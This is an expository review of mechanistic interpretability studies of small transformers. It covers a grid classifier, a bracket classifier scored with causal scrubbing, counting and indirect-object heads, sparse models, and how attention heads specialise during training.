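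This kind of cancellation can't have raised the two-filter explanation's scores much. If the scores measure agreement with the original model's answers, every changed answer lowers the score and nothing can cancel. If they measure accuracy against the labelling rule, a swap can hide damage only by correcting one of the model's mistakes, and the model makes only about 180. More generally, a score in the nineties is hard to interpret. Some months after the method was published, one of its developers wrote that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret its numbers.

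Agreement with the model's answers is even less useful for choosing between explanations. Casper's labelling rule agrees with the model on 98.6% of pairs, compared with 97.4% for the two filters and 98.7% for the four neurons, yet neither the filter nor the neuron explanation involves the model working through the rule's five steps. The rule correctly predicts about 150 more of the model's answers than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's filters do, which counts against their expectation that knowing the rule wouldn't improve their predictions of the model's behaviour.

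*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should test findings against explicit alternative hypotheses about the computation and ask whether their evidence can single out one explanation. On the grid, the most informative evidence would come from the pairs that the model gets wrong. The labelling rule mispredicts the model's output on all of them by definition, and so does Goldstein's hand-built model, because it reproduces the rule exactly. An explanation that predicted a large share of these mistakes, without predicting many on pairs the model gets right, would capture something about the trained model that the rule doesn't. Neither explanation has a published score on the pairs the model gets wrong.

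### Interpolation or a learned program

Casper accepted Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's claim that the model mostly interpolates. He thought work on hand-picked tasks encourages the belief that neural networks deep down learn programs, and he saw this model as a counterexample. To the extent that networks interpolate, he argued, researchers shouldn't expect to find the kind of tidy procedure that Nanda and colleagues found for addition. He also thought the result weakened the case for "microscope AI", the idea of learning about the world by examining what a trained network has learned, because a person could understand this network very well and still not recover the rule behind its data.

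Casper's other challenge had turned out differently. It used a small image classifier trained to give one label to digits that were very similar or very dissimilar to a particular image, and the other label to those in between. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that some units in its second-to-last layer detected that image and others detected its opposite. Casper called this a clear win because the network had developed a coherent and easily explained solution to a problem that its interpreters hadn't chosen.

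The grid task put little pressure on the model to learn the rule as a program. Each row has at most two changes of class, and about half of its pairs were in the training set, so a model can do well by storing one or two cutoffs per row, without computing x^1.5 or a remainder. It has to interpolate along y within a row, because neighbouring rows often have quite different patterns. The model's success shows that a network may learn a table when a table is sufficient, which is a narrower finding than Casper's.

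Goldstein's hand-built model also makes the distinction between interpolation and algorithm look less sharp. Its embedding is a table of cutoffs, and its MLP makes the same comparison for every row. If the trained model works similarly, Casper is right that it never learned the labelling rule, and Goldstein is right that it has an algorithm for using the irregular lists it memorised.

Goldstein expected those lists to become smoother with more training and proposed continuing for longer, in smaller batches or on all the pairs. Smooth lists would suggest that the model was approaching the curves in the rule. Retraining the model with whole rows left out would be a stricter test. Without the row x = 40, for example, the model would still learn an embedding for the token 40 from pairs where y = 40. A model that had learned the rule could still place the missing row's change of class between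 y = 64 and y = 65, while a model that stores cutoffs would have no cutoff for that row.

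## Heads that check different conditions in a bracket classifier

In the grid model, attention gathers the two numbers and the MLP computes most of the decision. Redwood Research proposed a different mechanism for a bracket classifier it studied in 2022, in which two late heads pass on the result of one test, a third late head passes on the result of another, and the model answers "balanced" only if both tests succeed. The researchers worked out these roles by hand and then checked them with causal scrubbing.

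### The model and its strings

A string of round brackets is balanced if every closing bracket closes an earlier opening one and no bracket stays open. The model that Chan and colleagues examined labels strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It has three layers with two heads each, and each position can attend to both earlier and later positions. Unlike the grid model, it rescales the residual stream before each component reads it. A start marker occupies position 0, which is also the output position. The brackets begin at position 1, and an end marker follows the last bracket.

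Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so head 0.0 is the first head of the first layer and head 2.1 is the second head of the third layer.

About 92% of the 100,000 training strings were random strings of even length, with extra balanced strings added until balanced ones made up about 26%. The remainder included odd-length strings and tricky strings that other models had misclassified. On the random strings, the model is 99.99% accurate, with a loss of 0.0003. It performs poorly on the tricky strings, which the researchers left out of their experiments. Their explanation therefore covers how the model classifies random strings correctly, and the model may behave differently on other kinds of strings.

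### How one head measures every suffix

A person could check a string by scanning it from right to left, adding 1 for each closing bracket and subtracting 1 for each opening one. The string is balanced if the total never drops below zero and finishes at zero. Scanning from the left works just as well. The researchers suspect this model works from the right because it gives its answer at the left end.

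An attention head can't keep such a total directly because its weights sum to one, so it produces averages. Head 0.0 instead measures the share of opening brackets. At each position, it attends roughly equally to that position and all later ones, which together form a suffix of the string. If a suffix has m brackets and a share p of them are opening brackets, the running total is m(1 − 2p), which is zero when p is 1/2 and negative when p is larger.

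The head's OV circuit makes this share easy to read. It writes nearly the same vector, h_open, for an opening bracket anywhere in the string, and nearly the same vector, h_close, for a closing one. The two point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.995. If the attention is perfectly even over the suffix, the head's output is

p h_open + (1 − p) h_close = (h_open + h_close)/2 + (2p − 1)(h_open − h_close)/2

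The first term on the right is the same for every suffix. The second changes only in size, along one direction, and the researchers use it alone as their approximation of what the head writes:

φ(p) = (2p − 1)(h_open − h_close)/2

It is zero for a suffix with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, positive along that direction if there are more opening brackets than closing ones, and negative if there are fewer.

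The description of the attention is most accurate at positions that hold an opening bracket. There, the head's score for another position doesn't depend on which bracket that position holds, so the weights depend only on where the head is reading from and how long the string is. These positions are enough to find a suffix with too many opening brackets. As a suffix is extended from right to left, its share of opening brackets can rise above 1/2 only when it reaches an opening bracket, so if any suffix has too many, at least one such suffix begins with an opening bracket.

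### From shares to an answer

The MLPs in the first two layers turn the shares into passes and failures. In the researchers' account, they compute two kinds of result:

- the count test, at position 1, which passes if the whole string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets (p = 1/2) and its first bracket is open;
- the suffix test, at every position, which passes if p is at most 1/2. Chan and colleagues call this the "not beneath horizon" test.

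An MLP could do both with very few neurons. A neuron that outputs max(0, p − 1/2) gives zero on every suffix that passes and a positive value on every suffix that fails. Checking for equal counts also takes a second neuron, which outputs max(0, 1/2 − p), because the share can be wrong in either direction. The model has to be quite precise. A 39-bracket suffix with 20 opening brackets has a share of 0.513, which the model must distinguish from 0.5. The researchers didn't test how the neurons achieve this.

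Heads 1.0 and 2.0 then copy the result of the count test from position 1 to the output position. This only requires fetching from a fixed position, much like moving x to the output position in the grid model.

Head 2.1 has a harder task, since it must combine up to 40 suffix results and a single failure is enough to make the string unbalanced. Its attention concentrates on the failed positions, and what it copies from them pushes the answer towards "unbalanced". With even attention over 40 positions, one failure would supply only 2.5% of the head's output. If the failed position's attention score is 5 higher than the other 39 scores, the softmax gives it about 79% of the weight. Here the changing attention pattern helps to classify the string, whereas in the grid model it is still unclear whether the changing pattern does anything useful.

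The strings "())(" and "(())" show the two tests at work. Both contain two opening and two closing brackets.

| Suffix starts at | Suffix of "())(" | p | 2p − 1 | Suffix of "(())" | p | 2p − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 |)( | 1/2 | 0 | (()) | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | ))( | 1/3 | −1/3 |) | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| 3 | )( | 1/2 | 0 | )) | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | ( | 1 | 1 | ) | 0 | −1 |

Both strings start with an opening bracket and have a share of 1/2 at position 1, so both pass the count test, and heads 1.0 and 2.0 should push towards "balanced" for each. In "())(", however, the suffix at position 4 is a single opening bracket. Its share is 1, so the string fails the suffix test and head 2.1 should push towards "unbalanced". In "(())" no share exceeds 1/2, so the string passes both tests.

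The count test is also needed. The string "()))" has shares of 1/4, 0, 0 and 0, which all pass the suffix test, so it fails only because it has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

Checking whether the first bracket is open is logically redundant. If a string has equal counts but starts with a closing bracket, the rest of it must contain one opening bracket too many, so the suffix test already fails at position 2. The model still makes this check separately, possibly because head 0.0 measures the share most cleanly at opening brackets, so its value at position 1 may be less reliable when that bracket is closing. The first bracket is also a very easy clue to learn. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) found that some small bracket classifiers judged unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone.

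### What the late heads add besides their assigned jobs

Before scrubbing, the researchers estimated how heads 2.0 and 2.1 each affect the answer. For each head, they kept its output from a given string, took all other inputs to the model's last step from random strings, and averaged the resulting scores. If each head checked exactly its own condition, a plot of the two effects would show four separate clusters, one for each combination of passing and failing the two conditions.

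| Count test | Suffix test | Expected from 2.0 and 2.1 | What the plot showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | balanced, balanced | As expected |
| Fail | Pass | unbalanced, balanced | As expected |
| Pass | Fail | balanced, unbalanced | 2.0 pushed towards "unbalanced" for about half |
| Fail | Fail | unbalanced, unbalanced | 2.1 sometimes pushed towards "balanced" |

Neither head responds only to its assigned condition. Head 2.0, which is assigned the count test, also responds to some strings that fail only the suffix test, such as "())(". The researchers' early evidence suggests this could happen because head 1.1, which has no role in their explanation, recognises some suffix failures and copies the information to position 1, where head 2.0 reads it.

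Head 2.1's lapses have a different source, which lies in head 0.0. Its attention isn't perfectly confined to the suffix, and some of it goes to the brackets before the current position. If b is the share of attention that goes to this earlier part, the head measures an adjusted share:

p_adj = b × p_before + (1 − b) × p

where p_before is the share of opening brackets in the earlier part. Take the string ")))))))(", with seven closing brackets before a final opening one, and suppose b is 0.6 at position 8. The true share there is 1, a clear failure, but the adjusted share is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which passes. Head 2.1 may therefore miss it. The error does no harm in this case, because the string contains one opening bracket out of eight and fails the count test anyway.

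The researchers proved that the adjusted test never causes a wrong answer as long as head 0.0 gives each bracket in the suffix more attention than each bracket before it, which it does. If the counts aren't equal, the string is unbalanced whatever the suffix test returns. If they are equal, the share over the whole string is 1/2. The adjusted share gives the suffix more weight than a plain average would, so it exceeds 1/2 exactly when the suffix has a higher share than the part before it, which happens exactly when the suffix's own share exceeds 1/2. In "())(", for instance, the part before position 4 has a share of 1/3, and b = 0.6 gives 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6, which still fails the test.

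The model needs head 2.1's suffix test to be right only when the counts are equal, because the count test makes up for its errors on other strings. A description of either head alone would miss this.

### Swapping the late heads' outputs

The researchers used causal scrubbing to score these descriptions. The simplest hypothesis was that only three heads matter for the final step, with 1.0 and 2.0 supplying only whether the counts are equal and 2.1 supplying only whether every suffix passes. For each string, the researchers replaced the outputs of 1.0 and 2.0 with those from two random strings that matched it on whether the counts were equal. They replaced 2.1's output with one from a string with the same suffix result, and took every other direct contribution to the final step from an unrelated string. They then checked whether the model still gave the original string's label.

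This recovered 88% of the loss. The loss was 1.31 on balanced strings and 0.25 on unbalanced ones. One reason for the difference is that "(())" could receive head 2.0's output from a string like "))((". Both strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the claim allows the swap, but head 2.0 pushes towards "unbalanced" on "))((", which starts with a closing bracket.

Adding "starts open" to the role of heads 1.0 and 2.0 rules out that swap. The recovered loss rose to 93%, and the loss on balanced strings halved to 0.65. The loss on unbalanced strings also fell to 0.18. It could have risen, because the new version allows some swaps for these strings that the old one did not.

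The improvement is good evidence that these heads use the first bracket. But the researchers noted that they could not have inferred from the 88% alone that anything was missing. Strings with equal numbers of open and close brackets and strings that also start with an open bracket overlap so much that a slightly wrong description of what the heads check still scores well.

The scores also provide little information about how heads 1.0 and 2.0 differ, because the explanation assigns them the same role and the tests always treat them as a pair. Strictly, then, the role belongs to the pair. The results table lacks a control that swaps the roles, assigning the count result to 2.1 and the suffix result to 1.0 and 2.0. A much lower score for that version would strengthen the case for these particular roles.

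### Tracing where the late heads get their information

The researchers then specified in the explanation where each test result comes from. They claimed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 depend only on whether the first bracket is open and on head 0.0's output at position 1, so their other inputs could come from other strings. The recovered loss fell from 93% to 88%, so the heads also use information the explanation omits, possibly including the suffix failures that head 1.1 copies to position 1.

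To check whether head 0.0 matters on these routes, the researchers replaced its output there with the output from a random string, and the score dropped further, to 84%. They considered the four-point difference significant, but it is smaller than one would expect if these heads got information about the counts only from head 0.0. The test supports a contribution from head 0.0 more firmly than it supports the full account of where the count result comes from.

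The researchers also tested how head 0.0 encodes the share by splitting its output into φ(p) and a remainder, then replacing the remainder with one from random strings. The score stayed at 88%, as expected if the part of the output that matters lies along the single predicted direction.

Head 2.1 was harder to explain. To check the claim that it uses only whether the suffix test passes at each position, the researchers drew its input at every position from a different string where the test had the same result at that position. The recovered loss fell from 93% to 77%, and the loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61. Since balanced strings are 26% of the data, they account for almost all of the average loss of 0.97.

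Small inaccuracies can greatly affect this test. Suppose that 2% of the vectors from passing positions still contain some sign of an unbalanced string. A balanced string of 40 brackets needs 40 replacements, and the chance that at least one of them contains such a sign is 1 − 0.98^40, or 55%. Head 2.1 responds to any failure, so a single bad replacement can change the answer. The researchers traced one inaccuracy to the end marker's position, which also holds information about the last bracket. Allowing for this improved the loss by about two standard errors.

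Replacing the plain share with the adjusted one raised the score from 77% to 84%. The string "((()" shows why. At position 4, the suffix is a single closing bracket, so the plain share of opening brackets is 0, the test passes, and the vector there could go into a balanced string. But if head 0.0 gives 0.6 of its attention to the three earlier opening brackets, the adjusted share is 0.6 and the test fails. The adjusted test therefore keeps that vector, which head 2.1 may treat as a failure, out of balanced strings. The higher score is the strongest sign that head 0.0's imperfect attention affects what head 2.1 receives.

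A further refinement exposed a weakness in the method. The researchers split head 2.1's input at each position into parts from different components and drew the parts from separate strings. This claim is more specific than the original one, so it should have scored no better, yet the score rose from 77% to 84% even with the plain share. They concluded that the gain wasn't legitimate, because mixing parts from several strings had diluted the signs of failure. The explanation also permits drawing all the parts from one string, which does the full damage. They suggested letting an adversary choose which of the permitted swaps to make together.

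The final test combined the account of how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get the count result with the adjusted account of head 2.1. It recovered 72%.

| Explanation tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Equal counts and suffix test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, with "starts open" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Adding the source of the count result | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
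| Adding the encoding along one direction | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Splitting 2.1's input, plain share | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| Splitting 2.1's input, adjusted share | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Combined explanation | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Outputs shuffled among strings | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The researchers observed that the combined loss of 1.22 is about the sum of the two losses it builds on, 0.53 and 0.68. But each of those already includes the 0.30 from the basic claim about the late heads. If the extra damage simply added up, the combined loss would be 0.30 + 0.23 + 0.38 = 0.91. The two sets of swaps therefore seem to do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects, as one would expect if both push balanced strings towards "unbalanced". For example, suppose the correct class leads by 10 and each set of swaps takes away 6. Either set alone leaves a lead of 4 and a loss of only 0.02, but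 both together put the correct class 2 behind and raise the loss to 2.13.

### Worse than a constant guess

A model that ignored its input and gave every string a 26% probability of being balanced would have a loss of 0.57, less than half the combined explanation's loss of 1.22. One of the researchers pointed this out in a comment under the results and conceded that the table should have included the comparison.

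That constant guess recovers 87% of the loss. Every version that splits head 2.1's input scores lower. Three others score 88%, which is not clearly better given standard errors of about one percentage point. Only the claim about the late heads that includes "starts open" is clearly better, at 93%.

The researcher argued that the explanation is still meaningful because the model is very confident, and the swaps preserve that confidence even when they make the answer wrong. Shuffling the outputs makes about 38% of the answers wrong and produces a loss of 4.30, so the loss on each wrong answer averages about 11, which corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of roughly 1 in 60,000. The constant guess never gives the correct class such a low probability. The researcher expected that rescaling the scrubbed model's scores to make them suitably less confident would bring its loss well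 below that of the constant guess.

The published accuracy allows a rough check. The combined explanation still gives the right class for 82% of strings, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". If one kept its answers but gave each a fixed confidence of 82%, the loss would be

−0.82 ln 0.82 − 0.18 ln 0.18 ≈ 0.47

which is below 0.57. So the defence holds, in that the scrubbed model retains real information about which strings are balanced. The margin is modest, however, and the calculation doesn't rescue the 72% as a measure of how much of the model the researchers understood. Another commenter replied that nobody else should be expected to care about numbers worse than a constant guess without very extensive justification.

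One of the method's developers later called explanations with scores like these partially correct, and added that results around 95% would have made "basically correct" a more appealing description. The same developer later said the work's main contribution was its negative results about interpretability, which helped persuade Redwood Research to abandon the field a few months afterwards. That judgement was also based on results from a language model, where the explanations had done worse.

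As an alternative, the developer proposed judging an explanation by what it lets people do, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. The bracket classifier suits this approach because it is known to fail on the tricky strings that the experiments left out. The current explanation can't predict those failures, because both the plain and the adjusted versions of the two tests label every string correctly. The researchers suggested using head 0.0's actual attention weights at each position instead of an idealised average, which would make the explanation less tidy but might show which strings the model gets wrong.

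## Which head roles recur, and when heads divide the work

In the bracket classifier, the late heads pass on the results of different tests, while in the grid model only heads 2 and 4 stand out clearly. Other small transformers help explain when heads divide a job and when several do the same one. Most of these models predict the next token or move instead of classifying inputs, so their results may not all apply to classifiers.

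### Two heads that add and subtract

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small models on a simplified version of indirect object identification. In the full task, the model should complete "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Adhikari kept just the names and two markers. After the names A, B, B the answer is A, and after A, B, A it is B. Six names give 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 possible sequences. The models have no MLP and an eight-dimensional residual stream.

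A one-layer model with one head gives each of the two names a probability of about 50%. With two heads, it gets every sequence right. Total head width is eight in both cases, so the one-head model probably fails because it lacks a second attention pattern, rather than space for more information.

In the two-head model, head 0 attends about equally to the first two names. Head 1 divides its attention between the repeated name and the name that occurs once. Adhikari compared each head's output with the directions for the correct and the incorrect name. Head 0's output lies closest to their sum and head 1's to their difference, so adding them gives

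(correct + incorrect) + (correct − incorrect) = 2 × correct

Head 0 separates the two names in the sequence from the other four, and head 1 selects between those two. The division isn't perfect, because head 1's output also points partly along the sum.

The attention patterns as described can't fully explain the subtraction. If both heads split their attention exactly evenly, the sequences A, B, B and B, A, A would give the output position the same vector, because each head would read the same two names in equal shares from the same positions. But the answers are A and B respectively, so the model would get one of them wrong. The choice must depend on uneven weights, such as 0.55 on one name and 0.45 on the other, which a strong OV circuit could enlarge. The averaged attention plots don't show this unevenness.

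Adhikari also replaced every name's embedding with the average name embedding, so only position distinguished the first three tokens. Head 0 kept its attention pattern, so it is mostly positional. Head 1 then attended mainly to the repeated name's position, so its usual attention to the other name must depend on which names occur. Adhikari doesn't report ablating either head of this model. There was also no held-out test, because every training batch contained all 60 sequences.

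A model with two layers of one head each also solves the task, but divides the work between layers. The first head gathers information at the repeated name's position, and the second head reads it from there. Adhikari tested this by subtracting the first layer's output from what the second head uses to form its queries, keys or values. Accuracy fell by about 100% for queries, 93% for values and 27% for keys. Guessing between the two names would be right half the time, so when accuracy fell to nearly zero, the altered model was mostly choosing wrong names. The subtraction probably did more than remove information, as zero ablation can. The second head does depend on the first, but the figures are a poor measure of how much information it receives through its queries, keys and values.

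### Sixteen heads that mostly do the same job

Counting gives a different result. In *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025) asked whether heads solve different subtasks or all solve the same one. Their model reads a string of 0s, 1s and 2s followed by an equals sign, then must output 4 if there are more 1s than 0s and 5 otherwise, followed by an end marker. The 2s are noise. Choosing between 4 and 5 is a two-class problem, so this model is closer to the grid and bracket classifiers than most models are. It has one layer with 16 heads, no MLP and no positional embeddings.

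The researchers trained a linear classifier on each head's output alone to test what information it contained. Accuracy was above 98% for about half of the heads and close to chance for about 40%. The test strings contained 151 to 200 of each of the two digits being counted, compared with at most 100 in training, so the successful heads had not just memorised lengths.

The successful heads compute an average. If n_0 and n_1 are the numbers of 0s and 1s, and a head gives each 0 w times as much attention as each 1, the share of its attention that goes to 1s is

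share = n_1 / (n_1 + w n_0)

ignoring other tokens. The head's output moves along a line between the vector it writes for a 0 and the one it writes for a 1, according to this share. Equal counts give a share of 1/(1 + w), so a single cutoff there separates the classes. In the successful heads, w is close to 1 and each 2 gets less than a tenth of the attention of a 0.

Any positive w works in principle, but the outputs are closer together when w is far from 1. When the counts are nearly equal, the share changes in proportion to w/(1 + w)², which is 0.25 when w is 1 and 0.08 when it is 10. One failed head had a w of about 4,900, so the differences between its outputs were roughly 1,200 times smaller than in a head with a w of 1. Another failed head gave each 2 about twice as much attention as each 0, so it counted the noise.

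Zsámboki and colleagues then changed only the attention weights. When they set the attention on 2s to zero and w anywhere between 0.1 and 10, all the heads came close to perfect accuracy. The failed heads therefore had good enough OV circuits, and they failed because of where they attended.

But the model uses these heads together. When the researchers kept one head and zeroed the rest, accuracy was 50% for 15 of the 16 heads, and the model needed all 16 for perfect accuracy. They found that most heads favour the same answer, either 4 or 5, whatever the input. Suppose head X adds 5 to the score for 4 when there are more 1s and adds 3 otherwise, while head Y adds −3 when there are more 1s and −5 otherwise. Alone, X always leads to the answer 4 and Y to the answer 5. Together they add 2 when there are more 1s and −2 otherwise, which gives the right answer every time.

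The need for all 16 heads may partly reflect the use of zero ablation. If Y were instead fixed at its average of −4, X alone would give 1 or −1 and solve the task. The researchers trace the preferences to the other part of the task, because the same output weights must also predict the end marker. They conclude that the heads behave like an ensemble when counting and cooperate mainly to produce the required format.

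They also report a correlation of 0.72 between the model's accuracy and a weighted average of the heads' separate accuracies. This is weaker evidence because the data points are checkpoints from four training runs, and both quantities may rise simply because training continues.

A single head can solve this task even with a width of one, as the researchers showed by constructing such a head. But none of 650 training runs with a one-dimensional embedding produced a perfect head. With a two-dimensional embedding, 1.7% of heads trained alone were perfect, compared with 0.2% of heads trained 64 at a time. A 64-head run was still more likely to contain a perfect head, since 100 such runs produced about 13, compared with fewer than two in 100 single-head runs.

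Attention and the MLP can also share the work. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) studied one-layer, one-head models that report how often each token occurs in a sequence. According to Zsámboki and colleagues, that study proposes two possible families of solution, relation-based and inventory-based counting, depending on the model's dimensions. The names suggest that relation-based counting compares tokens with each other, which attention can do, and that inventory-based counting compares them with a stored list, which an MLP could hold. Zsámboki and colleagues add that nobody has shown by examining the trained models that they use these solutions.

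### An averaging head that is easier to isolate

In an ordinary (dense) model, a head's job is hard to isolate because each part connects to many others. To address this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on Python code with most weights forced to zero, keeping about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). For each of 20 simple tasks that involved choosing between two continuations, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its mean. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with a similar training loss.

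One task is to close a Python list with one bracket if it is flat and with two if it is nested. A head in layer 2 attends almost evenly to the whole context and reads a signal that is active at opening brackets. It therefore writes roughly

depth signal = number of opening brackets / number of tokens

A head in layer 4 turns the depth signal into a yes-or-no answer. Its query grows with the signal, and the tokens' scores compete with an attention sink, a fixed option that absorbs attention when no token scores higher. If the sink scores 10 and a single token stands for the whole context, a token score of 5 attracts 0.7% of the attention and a score of 15 attracts 99.3%. The bracket classifier's head 0.0 also averages over brackets, but an MLP seems to apply the cutoff in that model.

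The account predicts specific mistakes. With a cutoff of 0.07, for example, the model should treat a list with one opening bracket in 20 tokens (a signal of 0.05) as flat and a list with two (0.10) as nested. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its signal falls to 0.05 and the model should mistake it for a flat list. Gao and colleagues found that the full model fails on long nested lists, and that an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier code comment can make it close a flat list with two brackets. These results are more convincing than a high score on ordinary inputs, because the researchers used the account to find errors they had not used to build it. The explanation of the bracket classifier has not passed a test like this.

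Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that averaging isn't unique to sparse models. This doesn't show that a single head does the averaging in a dense model. Even in the sparse model, isolating the circuit required manual work, including merging parts that seemed redundant. The circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out have another 1,217. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability.

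The sparse models also contain heads that fetch a single item. To choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark, a head in layer 10 uses one signal to find the opening mark and another to copy its type. Its QK and OV circuits therefore have separate functions that a person can name, which is rare in dense models. For a task about variable types, Gao and colleagues describe one head that copies a variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later head that uses the name to find that place.

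### Selecting neighbours and players

Matching also appears in models that find paths through a grid. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained models to write out the shortest path through a maze. The input lists which cells connect, in random order, and then gives the start and the target. They trained one model, with six layers and about 1.2 million parameters, on mazes without forks. Its head 3 in layer 5, which they call an adjacency head, attends mostly to cells one step away from the current cell along open passages.

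This role would fit the model's results. On held-out mazes of the same type, the model predicted the right next cell 97.3% of the time at random points before the end of the path, but only 71.5% at the first step. Partway along a corridor, the current cell has only one neighbour besides the cell the path just left, so a list of neighbours is enough to predict the next step. At the start there may be two neighbours, and the right choice depends on which one leads to the target.

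The evidence for the adjacency role is weaker than for the sparse model's averaging head. The researchers examined attention weights on 200 examples and calculated each head's direct contribution to the correct answer relative to the average of all other tokens. They didn't ablate the head, and they present the analysis as a way to find heads worth investigating. Some of the head's attention also appears to go to cells next to the current one but behind a wall. Linear probes found no clear map of the maze in this model, although they did in a larger one, so an adjacency head may not depend on a map that a probe can read at one position.

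In Othello-GPT, the split between heads for the current player's moves and heads for the opponent's extends beyond the first layer. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* reports that most heads are of these two types, and credits Hazineh and colleagues with discovering such heads. Their paper, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), notes that the model acts as white or black depending on the length of the move list. Since the players normally alternate, a head could pick out one player's moves by attending to every second position in the move list, without any information about the board. As in the grid model, a fixed preference for certain positions would be enough to carry one part of the input, although here that part contains many moves.

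### The same role in a different head

Head numbers don't correspond between training runs, because swapping all the weights of two heads in the same layer leaves a model's output unchanged. It is more useful to check whether a given role develops in every run, and in which layer, than to compare heads by number.

*Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers*, an undated study by a single author, tests this on prompts such as "Mara amber ; Ivo cedar ; Sera linen ; Q Ivo", where the answer is "cedar". The models have two layers of two heads. Three runs started with two pairs per prompt and moved to three, while the other three used three pairs throughout. All six ended with 100% accuracy on the test prompts. The table lists the head that best attends to the right place, the head that best copies the value, and the head whose ablation lowers accuracy most. "L2H1" means layer 2, head 1.

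| Run | Attends | Copies | Largest drop when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs first, seed 0 | L2H1 | L2H1 | L1H0 (81 points) |
| Two pairs first, seed 1 | L2H1 | L2H1 | L1H0 (45 points) |
| Two pairs first, seed 2 | L2H0 | L2H0 | L2H0 (79 points) |
| Three pairs, seed 0 | L2H0 | L2H1 | L1H0 (70 points) |
| Three pairs, seed 1 | L2H0 | L2H0 | L1H0 (73 points) |
| Three pairs, seed 2 | L2H0 | L2H0 | L1H1 (68 points) |

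Retrieval always ends up in layer 2, but the task nearly forces this because, as with induction heads, an earlier step has to connect "Ivo" with "cedar" before a head can find the value. Training reliably produces this arrangement, but that isn't evidence that layer 2 is a natural place for retrieval in larger models.

The study also compares how strongly each of the four heads attends to the right place across runs. The cosine similarity between runs' four-head profiles is above 0.97, even for runs that began with two pairs, where the top head varies. For the similarity to be that high, another head must also score fairly well in at least some of those runs, so the top head may not fill the role alone.

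A related step, working out which pair matches the question, was harder to locate. A probe for it stayed below the study's threshold of 0.85 in all six runs, while a test of whether the model uses the information reached that threshold in four. The study concludes that the model spreads this step over several components, which is reasonable, but six runs of one tiny design are not enough to establish it.

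Models with more heads also develop the same types of head in each training run, but in varying numbers. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, trained four copies of a two-layer language model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. In every copy, at least one first-layer head attends to the previous token and at least one second-layer head is an induction head.

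| Seed | Attends to current token | Attends to previous token | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:5 | 0:1, 0:4 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:6 | 0:1 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:2 | 0:4 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:6 | 0:0, 0:3 | 1:1, 1:3 |

The number of heads with a given role can vary between seeds: two seeds produced models with one induction head, and two others produced models with two. The remaining heads seem to handle common combinations of tokens. These models were trained on ordinary text, where continuing repeated sequences improves predictions, so a grid classifier has no obvious reason to develop the same types of head.

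### How heads become different during training

The same researchers measured when these types separate. Their measure, the refined local learning coefficient, describes how precisely training has fixed one part of a model. For a head, one holds all other weights constant and varies only the head's own weights, v, around their trained values. Let vol(ε) be the volume of nearby settings that change the loss by less than ε. The coefficient is

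λ = −lim log₂ [vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)] as ε approaches 0

λ is 1 if halving the allowed change in loss halves the volume, and 2 if it reduces the volume to a quarter. A larger λ means the weights need more precise settings.

Suppose a head has 100 weights and the loss rises by the sum of the squares of their deviations from the trained values. The volume is then proportional to ε^50, and λ is 50. If only two of the 100 weights affect the loss, the volume is proportional to ε and λ is 1. The second head is much simpler in this sense, even though it has as many weights as the first.

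Nobody can calculate these volumes directly for a real transformer, so Wang and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss at sampled weights − loss at trained weights)

Here n is the number of data samples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The procedure adds noise to the head's weights, keeps them near their trained values and measures how much the loss rises. It assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is often false midway through training. The researchers therefore trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact values.

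The heads' curves look alike early in training and then diverge, and heads that end up behaving similarly tend to have similarly shaped curves. Clustering the curves roughly recovered the types the researchers had identified separately, and clusters from the first seed mostly worked on the other three. However, each layer had only eight curves, and the researchers chose the number of clusters by eye. By the end of training, second-layer heads with low values do jobs that a short rule can describe, such as induction or matching brackets, while those with high values have memorised many token combinations.

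Measuring the loss on a different kind of data can reveal a finer division of work between heads. The two induction heads in the first model, 1:6 and 1:7, have almost the same coefficient on general text, but 1:6 has a clearly higher one on computer code. This suggested that 1:6 specialises in patterns common in code. Ablation supported this prediction, as removing 1:6 did the most damage to repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters.

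A head's role can also change during training. After 8,500 training steps, head 0:7 helped predict one set of token combinations. By step 50,000, ablating it mainly harmed the prediction of closing brackets, which head 1:5 also specializes in. The researchers then disrupted only the input that 1:5 receives from the first-layer heads that handle token combinations. Late in training, this raised the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on unnested ones. Head 1:5 apparently needs those earlier heads for nested brackets but can handle unnested ones without them.

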